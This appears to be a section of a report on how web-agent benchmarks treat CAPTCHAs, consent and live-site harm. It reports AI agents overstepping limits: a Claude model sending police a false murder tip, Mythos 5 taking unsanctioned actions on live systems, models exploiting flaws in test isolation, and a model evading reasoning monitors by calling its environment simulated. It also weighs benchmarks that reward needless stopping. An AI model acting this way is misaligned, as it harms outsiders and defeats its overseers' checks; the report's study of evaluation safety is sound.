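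The best-known case involved no barrier. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message saying that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

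The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The Philadelphia police learned about it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Submitting a short form, which the honeysite study counted as a success, was also how the agent gave the police false information about a real murder.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case Anthropic described, which is encouraging, but blocking known cases is easier than catching new ones.

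### What should count as success

Benchmark designers can treat a CAPTCHA as a skill to test, as interference to remove, or as a reason for the agent to stop. The same run can pass under one approach and fail under another. In the table, the "interference" column follows the rules of Emergence WebVoyager.

| What the agent does at a CAPTCHA | Skill to test | Interference to remove | Reason to stop |
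| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves it and finishes the task | Success | Not covered by the rules | Failure |
| Stops and tells the user | Failure | A person may solve it so that the run can continue | Success |
| Finishes the task on another website | Failure | Failure, as the task names the website | Depends on the user's instructions |
| Reports success without finishing | Failure | Failure | Failure |

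HLL, the test with ten families of simulated CAPTCHAs, treats solving them as a skill. The best argument for this is that the results are useful whether or not agents ought to solve CAPTCHAs. A company that protects accounts with a puzzle needs to know whether agents can solve it, and testing them on a simulated page harms nobody.

One objection is that developers try to raise whatever a benchmark measures. An agent trained to persist at CAPTCHAs may also persist when it meets a fee or a login, and Anthropic's October cases show that models already work around restrictions other than puzzles. This objection is serious for a live-site benchmark that gives points for getting in, but weak for tests of defences on simulated pages.

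Akkil and colleagues treat CAPTCHAs, rate limits and temporary outages as external constraints whose effect on the results researchers should minimise. The best argument for this approach is that an agent shouldn't score lower than another that uses pages equally well just because a website happened to challenge it more often. Akkil and colleagues also let a person help with CAPTCHAs, because they consider it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past them on their own.

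The "unrealistic" part has become less convincing as newer models solve more kinds of visible puzzle. The argument therefore depends more on the ethical part, which Akkil and colleagues don't explain. The ethical part also raises a question about their own rule, because when a person solves the CAPTCHA and the agent then continues, the website still has an automated visitor. That may be fine if the check is meant to stop mass abuse, but not if the site's owner has decided to refuse agents.

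Removing the interference also hides how often an agent needs help, which users would want to know. An agent that needs help on 30 tasks out of 100 is much less convenient than one that needs it on two, even if both eventually complete 70. The published results for Operator don't include how often a tester stepped in.

The third approach rewards an agent for stopping or for asking the user to deal with the barrier (a handover). In describing persistence, Anthropic treats stopping as what Claude should have done, which supports this approach. The company is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Claude for Chrome's safety rules against getting around human-verification checks also support this approach.

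One reason for an agent to stop is that it often can't tell why a website has blocked it. Walmart's bot checks stopped Meta's Muse by mistake, for example, while Amazon blocked it deliberately. The user loses some time if the agent stops unnecessarily, but an agent that gets in when it shouldn't may affect people who never agreed to be involved. If Mythos 5 had stopped at the sign-up CAPTCHA, the 15 systems would not have installed its package.

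A benchmark that rewards stopping can favor an agent that stops too often. Suppose it gives one point for each completed task and one for each correct stop, and 70 of its 100 tasks end at a barrier where stopping is right. An agent that gives up immediately on every task scores 70. A much more useful agent that completes 25 of the 30 tasks without a barrier, but stops correctly at only 40 of the 70 barriers, scores 65. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of task would prevent this, because the first agent would score zero on the tasks without a barrier.

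Researchers would also have to judge whether each stop was necessary. A consent banner isn't normally a good reason to give up, but a request for payment usually is. Handing control to the user doesn't guarantee that the site allows the agent to continue afterwards. For example, a user can log in to Amazon and solve any CAPTCHA, but that doesn't give Muse permission to shop there.

### Consent and terms of service

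Website owners have an interest in this dispute, but researchers often run live tests without involving them. Anupam and colleagues chose Expedia because it blocked their agents, then gave all 220 tasks to five models, for a total of 1,100 runs. They don't report asking Expedia for permission. They limited the possible effects by instructing the model that generated most of the tasks to include only searches for information. 1,100 searches would hardly affect a large travel site, though they might affect a small one. But researchers who choose a site because it blocks agents are sending it visits that its defences are meant to refuse, even if the visits are few.

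A site's terms of service may forbid agents even if its software lets them in, which is one reason WebVoyager has no login tasks. WebSP-Eval used accounts with invented names and dates of birth, which protects real people's privacy but may conflict with some sites' terms. Researchers who follow every site's terms will probably end up testing sites that are more open to agents, so they will learn less about barriers.

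Sometimes the agent's own developer prevents a visit. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, ran small, informal tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's safety list stopped requests to Reddit, the BBC, The Economist and The Verge before they were sent. CNN's server refused Claude, and a bot check left the agent with a blank page from Booking.com. Researchers who recorded all of these as blocked runs would wrongly attribute Anthropic's decision to sites such as the BBC.

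### Limiting harm on live sites

Written instructions don't reliably prevent harm. The Philadelphia model had five prohibitions, and none of them clearly covered a false tip. Fortune reported that another Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Software that intercepts the final request, as in ClawBench, could prevent both kinds of mistake, but researchers need to know which request to intercept. That is difficult when an agent invents its own tasks on random pages. Blocking every form would be safer but would also stop many ordinary searches.

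Testing can also go wrong when internet access is enabled on purpose, as it was in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs (95% Wilson interval 11–35%), and these affected real people and organisations. AISI enabled internet access as standard in its cyber testing at the time but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

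### Controlled test sites as an alternative

On a site they own, researchers can let an agent make the same mistakes without harming outsiders. A false tip on a replica of the police website would reach only a test database. The researchers also don't need another site owner's consent, and they can repeat a test as often as they like.

These benefits depend on keeping the agent inside the test. Anthropic believes its September incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard, a classifier that monitors for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found set-up errors in its isolated environments that models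 had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

A controlled site may also change how an agent behaves. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They may behave better on the real web, so the simulation may exaggerate the danger. But Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated while it was on the real internet. Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulated results outside the test.

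Monitoring of agents on live sites has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and so no real harm was occurring. Monitors that block actions during the run caught the behaviour reliably.
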